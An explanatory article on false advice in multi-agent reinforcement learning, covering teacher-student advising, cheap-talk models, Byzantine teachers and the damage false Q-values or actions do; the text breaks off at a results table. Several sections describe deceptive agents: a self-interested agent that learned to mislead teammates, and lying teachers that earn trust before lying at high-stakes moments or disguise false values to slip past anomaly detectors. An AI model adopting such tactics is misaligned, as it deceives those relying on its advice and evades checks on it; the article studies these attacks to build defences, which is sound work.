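# False advice in multi-agent learning: malicious and self-interested teachers, and defences against them

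## How learning agents give and take advice

Agent advising is a machine learning technique in which one program, the student, takes suggestions from another, the teacher, while learning a task, and so needs less trial and error. Both programs are agents, which means they observe a situation, choose an action and receive a numerical reward. Researchers have tried the technique on arcade games, simulated robot football and, more recently, programs that operate web pages.

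How much a student gains from advice depends on the teacher. A teacher may give false advice, meaning advice that differs from what its own knowledge supports. Some teachers do this to make other agents learn badly, and others do it to benefit themselves. A student usually cannot tell what kind of teacher it has, so researchers working on defences study how far it can limit the damage without identifying the liars.

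### Learning from rewards

In a simple example, a robot moves around a three-by-three grid with a charger in the top right corner. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Each move earns a reward of −0.1, except the move onto the charger, which earns 10. The robot has no map. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods by which such an agent learns to act better from rewards alone.

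Q-learning, one of the simplest of these methods, keeps a table with one number for each pair of cell and action. This number, the Q-value, is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that cell and acting well afterwards. After every move the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state (the cell the robot was in), a is the action it took, r is the reward that followed, s′ is the cell where it ended up, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value in that new cell. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The term in square brackets is the error, which is the move's newly estimated value minus its previous value in the table.

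Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, use these same rewards on a larger grid, with α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9. Put those values into the small grid, start with a table of zeros, and call the cell left of the charger B and the cell left of that A. On the robot's first trip from A through B to the charger, the entry for "right" in A drops to −0.01, because the move cost something and B still looked worthless. The entry for "right" in B rises to 1.0. On the second trip A's entry climbs to about 0.07, since B now looks worth reaching, and B's goes to 1.9. Value spreads backwards from the charger in this way, and after a great many trips the two rows settle:

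| Cell | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.91 | 7.02 | 7.91 | 8.90 |
| B | 8.90 | 7.91 | 7.91 | 10.00 |

This is slow. The robot has to make the last move 22 times before its entry passes 9.

The agent also has to find the charger. If it always picked the action with the highest entry, it would tend to repeat the first route that earned a reward, so agents sometimes explore instead. Under the usual method, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest entry otherwise. Mesto and Cruz start ε at 0.2 and let it shrink to 0.01. With only nine cells, random moves soon reach the charger. A teacher helps most in tasks that give a reward only after a long correct sequence of actions, because random moves may never produce that sequence.

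### What a teacher can hand over

In action advice, the teacher names a move, such as "right" in cell A. The student makes that move instead of its own choice, sees what reward follows and updates its table as usual. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, describe this as "a particularly lucky form of exploration". The teacher influences which entry the student updates, but the reward in the update still comes from the environment. The two agents need to share only a set of actions.

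In Q-value advice, the teacher sends its whole row of values for a state, which for cell A is: 7.91, 7.02, 7.91, 8.90. The student uses these values to correct its own and then chooses an action for itself. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the more flexible form, because agents' policies (their rules for choosing actions) keep changing and a recommended action may not suit the student's current one. Q-values also carry more information, such as that "down" is the worst move in A. But they enter the student's table before the student has received any reward that supports them.

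Besides action advice, teachers can pass on extra reward signals and batches of recorded experience, according to Castagna's (2025) thesis, *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the teacher-student methods surveyed there use action advice.

Torrey and Taylor found that whether a student keeps following advice depends a good deal on the starting values of its estimates. If these are too high, every untried action looks promising, and the student puts off repeating the one the teacher recommended. Students benefit much more from advice when the starting values are low, so Torrey and Taylor used low values.

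### Advice on a budget

Most later work builds on Torrey and Taylor's set-up, in which an agent that has already mastered a task watches a beginner. The teacher sees each state the beginner meets and each action it takes, but not its inner workings, and can give advice only n times, a limit called the advice budget. They set this limit because human students, whom they hoped eventually to teach the same way, have limited patience, and because some settings restrict communication. Too much advice can also hold back a student that differs a lot from its teacher.

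The problem is then one of timing, and they compared four rules. Early advising spends the budget in the first n states. Importance advising saves it for states where the choice matters, which the teacher judges by the spread of its own Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In the trained grid above, I is 1.88 in cell A and 2.09 in cell B, so a teacher with a threshold of 2 would advise in B but not in A. In mistake correcting, the student announces its intended move, and the teacher advises only if the state is important and the move is wrong. In predictive advising, a classifier instead predicts the student's next move from its past behaviour.

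In Pac-Man, a budget of just 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in a single well-played game, sped up learning over hundreds of games. Importance advising did slightly better than early advising, and mistake correcting did better than both. Weak teachers could help strong students if the teachers concentrated on mistakes. With advice from teachers that averaged 2,600 points, students whose view of the game let them reach about 3,800 learned faster and then overtook their teachers. In Mountain Car, an easier task where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, the gains were smaller and the classifier was right only about half the time.

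Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pairing and reported the best, so these numbers are somewhat favourable. Still, no teacher made its student worse in the Pac-Man pairings where the two had mismatched views of the game.

### When every agent is still learning

When all the agents in a group start learning from scratch, none of them is an expert who can teach the rest. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017) argued in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that such agents can still teach one another, because they explore different parts of the task and one may already know a situation that another doesn't. In their method, AdHocTD, an agent can be a student at one step and a teacher at the next.

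The importance measure above is a poor guide here, because a beginner's Q-values spread apart or bunch together depending on what it happened to try. AdHocTD therefore brings in visit counts. An agent that has been in a state n times asks the others for help with probability

P(ask) = (1 + v)^(−√n)

With v at 0.5, the value they used, it always asks in a new state (as long as its budget lasts), asks two times in three after one visit, 13% of the time after 25 visits and less than 2% after 100. An agent that receives the request answers with probability

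P(give) = 1 − (1 + w)^(−I·√n)

where n is now the answering agent's own count for that state, I is the spread of its Q-values there, and w is 1.5. An agent that has never been there does not answer, and neither does one whose Q-values for the state are all equal. Each agent has one budget for asking and another for answering. If several answers come back, the student goes with the majority.

Da Silva and colleagues tested AdHocTD in Half Field Offense, a simulated football task in which three learners try to score against a goalkeeper that runs the code of a RoboCup champion team. Over 5,000 practice episodes, averaged across 50 runs, agents using AdHocTD scored more often than unadvised learners from about episode 1,400 to the end, and they used less than 40% of their advice budget. Da Silva and colleagues also tried Torrey and Taylor's scheme with this group of beginners. It used up its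 budget by about episode 750, and for most of that period the agents scored worse than with no advice. Adding one trained expert to the group did not fix the problem, because the two beginners kept giving misleading advice, although no agent in the experiment was lying.

Visit counts are a coarse measure of how well an agent has learned, as da Silva and colleagues acknowledge, because they record only how often the agent has visited a state, and many other things affect learning. The teacher also doesn't share its count with the student, who learns only that somebody answered.

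Later work eased two of the method's limits. Counting visits is useless in large tasks because the same state hardly ever comes up twice. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved budgeted advising to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table. As Ye and colleagues describe it, their agents judge how familiar a state is by how closely one network predicts another's output for it. Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hand-written rules with agents that learn when to ask and what to advise. The training rewards advice that speeds up the other agent's learning. Omidshafiei and colleagues warn against judging advice only by the reward that comes right after it, since a student can collect that reward without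 having learned anything.

### Action advising in 2025 and 2026

The advising arrangement has changed less than the teachers have. *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still uses a pre-trained expert and a fixed advice budget. The student asks for advice when a state looks different enough from those it has already met. On the Atari game Freeway, raising the budget helped up to about 15,000, but raising it further to 35,000 added very little.

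In other work, the teacher is now often a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images. One advantage, noted in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), is that nobody has to train a separate teacher for each task. These teachers know a lot but are often wrong. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026) have a small student ask for advice only when its own action probabilities are close to even, which happened on 1.2% to 13.3% of training steps in six of their test environments. In a card-matching game, the teacher scored zero when it played alone, but its student reached the maximum score.

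Unlike the student in the grid world, this one keeps no Q-table. It learns from advice through training that directly raises the probability of the move the teacher named. When Bonetta and colleagues removed this imitation step and had the student only carry out the advised moves, performance collapsed everywhere. They also tried weighting each piece of advice by how well things went afterwards, which should filter out bad suggestions, but found no consistent benefit. The environment's rewards may therefore not correct for a poor teacher's advice.

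Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, used two small language models as teachers in a simulated navigation world. A student that asked for advice at every step did worse than one that never asked. A selective student made over 97% fewer calls than the one that always asked, and gained a little on one task and nothing measurable on the other. Its elaborate rule for choosing when to ask did no better than making the same number of calls early on, which is roughly Torrey and Taylor's 2013 baseline.

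Advice can also be longer than a single move. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a small model to operate web pages. When this student model fails a task, GPT-4o may demonstrate the whole task. GPT-4o also fails many of the tasks, so the system uses past attempts to estimate whether a demonstration is likely to succeed before requesting one. Together with some trimming of the student's training data, this cut calls to GPT-4o by 22.6% on average at a similar success rate.

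### Bandits and regret

The evidence so far comes from experiments. For proofs, theorists often use the bandit problem, which has no grid and no delayed consequences. An agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, called "arms" after slot machines, and each arm gives a random reward whose average the agent does not know. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls this the simplest possible reinforcement-learning problem.

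Suppose arm 1 pays one coin 60% of the time and arm 2 pays one coin 50% of the time. The yardstick is regret, the reward an agent loses on average compared with always having chosen the best arm. Over T rounds,

R(T) = T·M − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T)

where M is the best arm's average and m₁, m₂ and so on are the expected averages of the arms the agent picks in each round. In this example every pull of arm 2 costs 0.1. An agent that picks at random for 1,000 rounds has a regret of 50. One that tries each arm 50 times and then sticks with whichever did better pays 5 for the trial, but about one time in six it settles on the wrong arm and loses another 90. Its regret averages about 19.

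Under better rules, the agent never entirely stops trying arms that look worse. The best known, UCB1, adds a bonus of √(2 ln n / k) to each arm's observed average, where n is the number of pulls so far and k the number of times that arm has been tried, and picks the arm with the highest total. For example, if after 100 pulls arm 1 has averaged 0.6 over 90 tries and arm 2 has averaged 0.5 over 10, their totals are 0.92 and 1.46, so the agent tries arm 2 again. Under UCB1, regret grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. No rule can do better than logarithmic growth in general. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) credits these two results to Auer and colleagues (2002) and Lai and Robbins (1985), respectively.

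In a two-armed bandit problem, a teacher that has already pulled both arms thousands of times could spare the student nearly all the regret from exploring by naming the better arm. Because the problem is so simple, researchers can prove how much regret remains when some teachers lie.

### Teachers who mean well

Such a proof must include assumptions about what the teachers may do. The early advising methods assumed that teachers help. Torrey and Taylor's teacher always recommends the action it would take under its own good policy. Omidshafiei and colleagues give the whole team a single reward, so no agent gains by misleading another. Da Silva and colleagues explicitly assume cooperation and say that self-interested agents would require trust mechanisms, which they leave to later work.

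The assumption that teachers are benign has lasted. Bonetta and colleagues expect their teacher to make mistakes, but they require some competence in it and offer no guarantee against systematically misleading guidance. Experimenters who include bad advice often model it as an error rate. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) simulates advisers that are 100% or 90% accurate, and Mesto and Cruz's advisers recommend the worst available move with a fixed probability. Such advisers err at random, rather than choosing the moment when a wrong answer would do most harm. Ye and colleagues noted in 2020 that, apart from an earlier method of their own, advising methods considered only benign and cooperative agents. Their earlier method included malicious agents and used differential privacy, a way of adding calibrated randomness, to reduce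 those agents' impact.

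## Error, malice and self-interest as sources of false advice

Suppose the robot in the three-by-three grid is in cell A, the top left corner, and asks four teachers for a move. All four answer "down", the worst move in that cell.

Four teachers might give a student robot looking for a charger the same bad advice, to move "down", for different reasons. The first is trying to help, but it is still learning, and its own table of action values wrongly ranks "down" highest. The second learned on a map with the charger in the bottom left corner, and honestly passes on what worked there. The third is a robot that needs the charger itself and wants the student out of the way. The fourth wants the student to learn badly, and chose "down" because its accurate table ranks that move lowest.

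### Four kinds of bad teacher

| Teacher | What it wants | What it knows | When it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | The student to do well | Less than it thinks | Never |
| Honest, with different goals | Success as its own reward defines it | Its own task, which is not the student's | Never |
| Self-interested | Its own reward | Which of the student's actions would pay the teacher | When a lie pays better than the truth |
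| Malicious | The student to learn badly | In the worst case, the student's task and how the student uses advice | When a lie does more damage than the truth |

In da Silva and colleagues' football experiment, beginners misled one another by mistake. A self-interested teacher might gain the charger, a sale, or more influence over what the student does next.

Advice is false when it contradicts what the teacher believes, so only self-interested and malicious teachers give it. One can also judge advice by its results. *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning* (2023) defines beneficial advice as an action that earns the student more than its own choice would have. The two tests often conflict, because an honest teacher who is mistaken can do harm and a malicious teacher who is mistaken may help by accident. The student sees only results, so it can estimate whether advice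 is beneficial but cannot directly check whether it is sincere.

Self-interested and malicious teachers behave differently when they have nothing to gain from giving false advice. If there are two chargers, the robot that wanted one for itself has no reason to mislead anybody, but the malicious teacher still falsely says "down".

### A selfish agent that learned to mislead

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent that maximises only its own reward will learn to mislead others without being trained to. Their agents move around a grid and see only part of it. At each step, every agent turns what it sees into a list of numbers, sends the list to the agents within range, and combines the lists it receives to choose a move. The numbers acquire their meaning during training, because corrections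 to a receiver's behaviour flow back through the message into the sender's network. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that such a channel in effect turns several agents into one large network. The messages describe what an agent sees and don't recommend a move, but they influence other agents' actions much as advice does.

In the first of three tasks, coverage, six agents on a 24-by-24 grid with obstacles earn 1 for each cell that no agent has visited before. In split coverage, a wall with a single gap divides the grid, all six agents start on the left, and only cells on the right earn anything. In path planning, each of sixteen agents in a small warehouse has its own goal and earns 1 for every step, out of 50, that it spends on that goal. Two agents can't occupy the same cell.

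First the whole team trained to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. Blumenkamp and Prorok then froze the team, replaced one member with a self-interested agent, and trained only that agent. Its parameters moved in the direction

g = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) · A(s) ]

Here πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ, given what all the agents observe, and A(s) is how much better the self-interested agent did than expected. The gradient ∇ is taken over that agent's own parameters, including those that produce its messages. Since the sum runs over all the agents, the rule strengthens any message that led the others to act in ways that benefited the sender. The team's training used the same formula with every agent's A(s) added together. Neither version adds a reward for false messages or for a teammate's failure.

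The table gives the average return per agent over 100 test episodes.

| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, everyone cooperative | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Team, with a silent self-interested agent | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Team, with a self-interested agent that sends messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Team, after adapting to that agent | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| Self-interested agent, silent | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
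| Self-interested agent, sending messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Self-interested agent, after the team adapts | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks. Most of the team's loss also came from the messages rather than from selfish movement. In path planning, a silent self-interested agent made each of its fifteen teammates lose about one step. Once it could send messages, it spent about 20 more steps on its own goal, and each teammate lost about 19.

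Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder to reconstruct a cooperative agent's view from its messages. It worked well on the cooperative agents, but from the self-interested agent's messages it produced a false goal or a false map of the cells that agent had covered. This alone doesn't prove deception, since a decoder trained on other agents would also misread a private code. But Blumenkamp and Prorok also decoded the receivers' estimates of the whole team's coverage, and found that the self-interested agent's messages had corrupted those estimates.

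In a further test they divided the grid in half, with the self-interested agent alone on one side and the team on the other, and left the communication links intact. The agents no longer competed for cells, and performance was the same with and without the self-interested agent's messages. This fits the definition of a self-interested teacher, because a malicious one would have kept trying to lower the team's score.

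Finally, the team resumed training with the self-interested agent still present. Blumenkamp and Prorok describe the team's performance afterwards as "on par" with that of the original team. This is about right for split coverage and path planning, where the team regained close to 90% of what it had lost. In the coverage task it regained about 70%, and its score of 60.8 was slightly below the 63.2 that a fully cooperative team scored without communication. Afterwards, the self-interested agent earned less in every task than it had when it was silent.

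The recovery is encouraging because it came from continued training on ordinary rewards. But Blumenkamp and Prorok left to future work the case where both sides keep learning, in which the liar could respond and might do better. In other ways the experiment favoured the liar. Its training rule used the inner workings of its teammates' networks, which an outsider would rarely have access to, and it trained for at least twice as many steps as the team had. The teammates were also frozen while it learned to mislead them, so the initial damage was to their behaviour rather than their learning.

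### What a self-interested teacher can still convey

In the coverage task, agents can't share cells, so each cell one agent takes is lost to the others. The interests of teacher and student often conflict less than this. A classic economic model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a student can learn from a teacher who wants nearly the same thing.

Messages in the model, like ordinary advice, are cheap talk, meaning they cost nothing to send and do not bind the sender. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes cheap talk from signalling, where a message is credible because it is costly, and from persuasion, where the sender commits to a rule about what it will reveal. It lists a free, learned channel like Blumenkamp and Prorok's as the machine-learning counterpart of cheap talk.

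Say a student robot has to decide how much to charge its battery, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the teacher knows it. The student chooses an amount a and loses (a − θ)². The teacher sells electricity and wants the student to charge a little more than it needs, so the teacher loses (a − θ − b)². The student knows b, the teacher's bias.

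If the teacher has a bias of 0.1, its exact reports are not credible. If the student believed them, a teacher that saw 0.5 would report 0.6. A student that expected this would subtract 0.1, the teacher would then add 0.2, and so on.

A vaguer report can work. Suppose the teacher says only "low" or "high", depending on whether θ is below or above some cutoff c. On hearing "low", the student's best choice is the middle of the range from 0 to c, which is c/2. On hearing "high", it is (1 + c)/2. For the teacher to report honestly on both sides of the cutoff, it must be indifferent between the two words when θ is exactly c. Its ideal amount there, c + b, must then lie halfway between the student's two responses:

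c + b = ½ · [ c/2 + (1 + c)/2 ] = ¼ + c/2

so that

c = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3. The student charges to 0.15 on "low" and to 0.65 on "high". A teacher that sees 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". The teacher is tempted to exaggerate, but with only two words available it could do so only by saying "high", which would make the student charge more than the teacher wants.

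At b = 0.25 the cutoff reaches 0, leaving no values of θ for "low". A more elaborate code would not help. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone) the teacher in effect reports only which of several intervals contains θ. The indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, so N intervals fit only if 2b·N(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.1 allows at most two intervals, 0.05 allows three and 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or above there is only one, so the student learns nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem holds.

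Even one word from a biased teacher helps the student a lot. With no advice, the student would charge to 0.5 and have an average squared error of 0.083. Hearing "low" or "high" from a teacher with a bias of 0.1 cuts this by 63%, to 0.031. The teacher's average loss also falls, from 0.093 to 0.041. It would fall to 0.010 if the teacher could commit to reporting θ exactly, so the teacher is also worse off for not being believed.

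There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the teacher says anything and the student ignores it. The formula doesn't show whether agents that learn by trial and error will end up there. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simple reinforcement learners play the game with six possible states, 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias. The pairs settled into equilibria, or very close to them, and shared less information as the bias grew. At intermediate levels they reached the most informative equilibrium or the next best. Communication stopped at a bias of about 0.3 rather than 0.25 because there were only six states. A teacher that sees the lowest state, 0, can lead the student to take an action of either 0 or 0.6, the average of the other five states, and it prefers to be honest as long as its bias is below 0.3.

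In one variant, where low states were more likely than high ones, the student did worse at some levels of bias than if it had ignored the teacher, and the teacher did better. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation. This shouldn't happen to a rational student, which can always ignore the teacher's advice, but a student that is itself a learning program may not have that protection.

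In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a setting where only the teacher learns, using Q-learning, while the student always knows the teacher's current habits and responds optimally. With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the teacher's behaviour never settled. For high states it kept using the same vague message. For lower states it kept learning to exaggerate by using the message that had until then meant a slightly higher state, and the meanings kept shifting as the student adjusted. Yet both sides did better than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. Nearly every message in the lower range exaggerated the state, judged by what the message had meant a moment earlier, but the student could still work out roughly what the teacher saw.

 

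The same may not hold for a beginner, because the student in this model is always up to date and a learning student usually isn't. Calvano and colleagues themselves conjecture that a student who adjusts more slowly than the teacher would get less information, and perhaps none.

A malicious teacher has no interests in common with the student. It might, for example, know which of two slot-machine arms is better and want the student to pull the other. If it always named the worse arm, a student that knew its aim could do the opposite and always pull the better one. The teacher's best policy against such a student is to name an arm at random, which leaves the student no worse off than it would be without advice. A malicious teacher can therefore harm only students that mistake it for another kind of teacher.

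### Hard cases

The teacher with the wrong map is honest, but when it advises "down", the student cannot distinguish that advice from a malicious teacher's. Most advising research avoids this problem by assuming that teacher and student have the same reward. *Adaptive Action Advising with Different Rewards* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its teacher, trained on one reward, observes the student in a new environment and uses the data to adapt its own estimate of the reward. In a grid world, an Atari skiing game and Pac-Man, this improved the students' returns and reduced the experience they needed. The method relies on the teacher meaning well, because a self-interested teacher could use the same observations to lie more convincingly. Students also do not necessarily favour the teacher whose rewards would serve them best. When Mesto and Cruz gave teachers different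 rewards for the same goal, students consistently preferred those offering low, steady rewards to those offering much higher but more variable ones.

A teacher that gives good advice before it starts lying is harder to classify. Suppose a student follows a teacher as long as at least 90% of its advice has been good. The teacher gives good advice 90 times and then lies ten times, in states where a wrong move loses 10 units of reward instead of the usual 0.1. Its record never falls below 90%, and the student loses 100 units. A mistaken teacher with the same record errs at random. If one state in ten carries the larger loss, its ten errors lose the student about 11 units in total. Torrey and Taylor's importance measure, designed to identify when advice helps most, would work equally well for choosing when to tell these lies.

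None of the first 90 pieces of advice was false, and a student that stopped listening at that point would have benefited overall. "Malicious" therefore has to describe the teacher's aim over the whole relationship, while "false" describes a single piece of advice. A self-interested teacher, or a language model with a hidden aim, may also start with true advice and mislead the student later if the later gain is large enough.

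A faulty machine has no aim. If its position sensor is broken, its advice matches its data, but the data are wrong. If the sensor works but the transmitter turns every "right" into "down", the advice differs from the data, though without any intent to deceive. It makes more sense to count this as error too, because the fault doesn't respond to what the student does. A student that notices the pattern can reverse it, and the transmitter won't change in response.

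### Assuming the worst

A student can seldom tell these cases apart, so theorists often model all four kinds of bad teacher as a Byzantine agent and assume nothing about its behaviour. The name comes from a distributed computing problem in which generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. A Byzantine teacher may know the student's algorithm, coordinate with other Byzantine teachers, give true advice for any length of time, or send random numbers.

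A guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of messages covers any bad teacher, whatever its motive, so one proof is enough. The proof needs no estimate of the teacher's bias, whereas the cheap-talk cutoff depends on that bias. The guarantee also covers liars that adapt to the defence, which Blumenkamp and Prorok's re-adaptation test did not.

Byzantine teachers may send any message, so a guarantee that rests on advice alone needs an honest majority. Suppose two teachers recommend arm 1 and two recommend arm 2. The student would hear the same advice whether arm 1 were better and the second pair were lying, or arm 2 were better and the first pair were lying. No way of combining the messages can distinguish these cases, so the student has to pull the arms itself to learn which is better.

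Sincere teachers trained on the wrong map also count towards that limit. If a defence tolerates four bad teachers out of nine, two such teachers use up half of it. Assuming that a teacher is Byzantine also discards useful information. The electricity seller with a bias of 0.1 could cut the student's error by 63%, but a student that treats the seller as Byzantine, and has no other teacher to compare it with, can't safely use any of its advice.

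A designer can get a self-interested teacher to tell the truth by changing its rewards so that truthful advice brings it more than false advice. Remedies of this kind cannot be applied to a teacher modelled as Byzantine, because it has no known reward to change.

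## How false advice harms a learner

A student that follows false advice loses some reward immediately. It may also learn wrong estimates, which continue to reduce its reward after the false advice stops. The size of each loss depends on where the advice enters the learning rule.

Suppose a state has two actions. One is good, and the student currently values it at 5. The other ends the episode with a reward of 0, and the student has already learned to value it at 0. A liar wants the student to choose the second action anyway.

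### A false action

If the liar recommends the worthless action and the student obeys, the episode ends with nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1 the update is

Q ← 0 + 0.1 · (0 − 0) = 0

The student has lost about 5, but its table is unchanged, and on its next visit it will choose the good action unless somebody interferes again. A student that had overrated the worthless action at 6 would even learn something from the lie, because the reward was real and would lower its estimate to 5.4.

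The less visible harm is that the student tries the action the liar recommends instead of a more useful one. If the student hasn't yet found the good action, each false recommendation delays its discovery.

Q-learning's update rule helps it here because it values the next state by the best action available there, whatever the student does next. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the student actually takes. Suppose a student in the trained three-by-three grid moves right from A to B, and a liar then sends it back left. Q-learning leaves the entry for "right" in A at 8.90. Sarsa computes a target of −0.1 + 0.9 × 7.91, or 7.02, and the entry falls to 8.71, so the liar has made a good move look slightly worse.

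Students that imitate their teachers, like those in Bonetta and colleagues' work, are even more vulnerable, because a false recommendation changes their behaviour before they receive any reward.

### A false value

The liar could instead send a number, claiming that the worthless action is worth 20. The effect depends on how the student uses that number. In *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint* (Zhu, Leung and colleagues, 2020), the student uses it in the most direct way, replacing its own entry with the teacher's and then taking whichever action has the highest value. Teachers answer only if they have updated their value more often than the student has, but they count their own updates, so a liar could claim any amount of experience.

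With 20 in its table, the student chooses the worthless action, receives 0 and corrects the entry by a tenth of the error. After n tries the false value is 20 × 0.9ⁿ:

| Tries | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 20.00 | 18.00 | 11.81 | 6.97 | 5.08 | 4.58 |

The student needs 14 tries before the false value falls below 5 and the student returns to the good action. If the good action is really worth 5, the student has lost about 70 in reward from one false value, compared with 5 from one false recommendation.

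Bigger lies last longer, though not by much. A false value of 200 takes 36 tries to wear off and one of 2,000 takes 57, so each tenfold increase adds about 22 tries. A higher learning rate shortens these times, and at 0.9 the original lie wears off after a single try. But a student with such a high rate overreacts to every lucky or unlucky reward.

The student corrects these lies by trying the action they overvalue. A lie that undervalues a good action lasts longer because it leads the student to avoid that action. Suppose there are four actions, the good one gives a reward of 5 and the next best gives 1. The liar reports that the good action is worth −20. Correcting this takes 18 tries, slightly more than before, but the student now makes those tries only when it explores at random. If it explores on 10% of visits, it picks the good action on one visit in 40, and the correction takes about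 720 visits. At an exploration rate of 1%, where Mesto and Cruz's students end up, it takes about 7,200.

A lying teacher also has to avoid being noticed. Hossain, La and colleagues (2023) present *BRNES*, a method that lets robots share Q-values when some of them may be lying. They point out that a simple anomaly detector might catch a teacher that always sends huge values, while very small changes to the values would have little effect. Their simulated attackers therefore shuffle the values among the actions and add noise about as large as the maximum reward. Shuffling can do both kinds of damage at once because it may give a bad action a high value and the good action a low one, and every number still looks plausible.

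False values can also spread. In the trained grid, moving right from B reaches the charger and is worth 10. Suppose a liar sets the value of "down" in B to 20. The student moves down to the middle cell, from which it may step back up to B. Because B now looks very valuable, the middle cell's value for "up" rises too, and each cell's inflated value then helps keep the other's high. Without random exploration, the student goes round this loop 31 times before it moves right, so a one-move trip takes 63 moves. If the middle cell's values had stayed at 8.90, "down" would have dropped below 10 after 17 tries.

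### Which kind of advice does more harm

The worked example suggests that shared Q-values can impair learning more directly than action advice does. Hossain and colleagues chose to share Q-values for the opposite reason, that such advice "does not impair the performance of the agent's learning directly". The paper they cite for this claim, by Zhu and colleagues, also suggests otherwise. It argues that recommended actions "do not inherently change the student's policy", and presents this as a weakness. In one of its runs, where two predators hunt a prey on a grid, a predator received seven pieces of action advice in a particular state while its estimate for the recommended move gradually rose. Under Q-value sharing, a single value immediately made that move the predator's highest-rated.

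This leverage is useful when teachers are honest, and Zhu and colleagues' learners did better with shared values than with recommended actions in all three of their games. A lying teacher gets the same leverage, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes shared values rarely hinder the student. Early mistakes were corrected in their example, but they warn that this could take a long time where rewards are random or the values change sharply during learning.

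Hossain and colleagues' argument is reasonable, however, because their student keeps 85% of its own estimate and adds 15% of the advised value, rather than overwriting its table, and then chooses for itself. If a teacher falsely values the worthless action at 20, the student's estimate becomes 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × 20 = 3, which is still below the good action's 5. The student keeps choosing the good action and loses nothing, whereas an obedient student told to take the worthless action would have lost 5. The difference matters most where one wrong move can do serious damage, as when a car changes lanes.

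That protection works against only one lie. If the liar is the only teacher answering, a second false 20 on the next visit raises the estimate to 5.55, and the student takes the worthless action. If the lies continue on every visit, the estimate after each piece of advice climbs until it levels off at about 12.8, where each lie raises it by as much as the last try lowered it. An obedient student that hears a false recommendation on every visit would do just as badly while the lies last, but it would return to the good action at once when they stop. The student that mixed in the false values makes about eight more mistakes after the lies stop.

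Q-value advice does less harm than action advice when lies are rare and the student gives the teacher's Q-values little weight. Action advice does less harm if the student would otherwise copy those Q-values. False action advice is a greater danger to an obedient student if the student's mistakes are irreversible.

### When Q-learning recovers by itself

In all these examples the student eventually recovers if the lies stop. Zhan and Taylor (2015), in *Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains*, proved that this holds for action advice in general. Their theorem concerns a student with a Q-table and a teacher with a finite budget. It relies on the standard conditions under which Q-learning reaches the correct values:

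- The student tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rates for each entry add up to infinity, so that no early error is too large to undo.
- The squares of those rates add up to a finite number, so that random rewards eventually average out.

A finite number of bad recommendations breaks none of these conditions. After the last one, the student is doing ordinary Q-learning from an unusual starting table, and Q-learning reaches the same values from any start. The same reasoning covers a finite number of false Q-values, although Zhan and Taylor didn't consider them. It also applies to good advice, so a perfect teacher with a finite budget can speed a student up but can't raise the level it finally reaches.

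They tested this with teachers that could each give 1,000 pieces of advice. One task was a chain of 50 states, where the student starts at one end and loses a point for every step until it reaches the other end. The second was Pac-Man, where the students used Sarsa.

| Teacher | Chain, total reward | Chain, last episode | Pac-Man, total reward | Pac-Man, final score |
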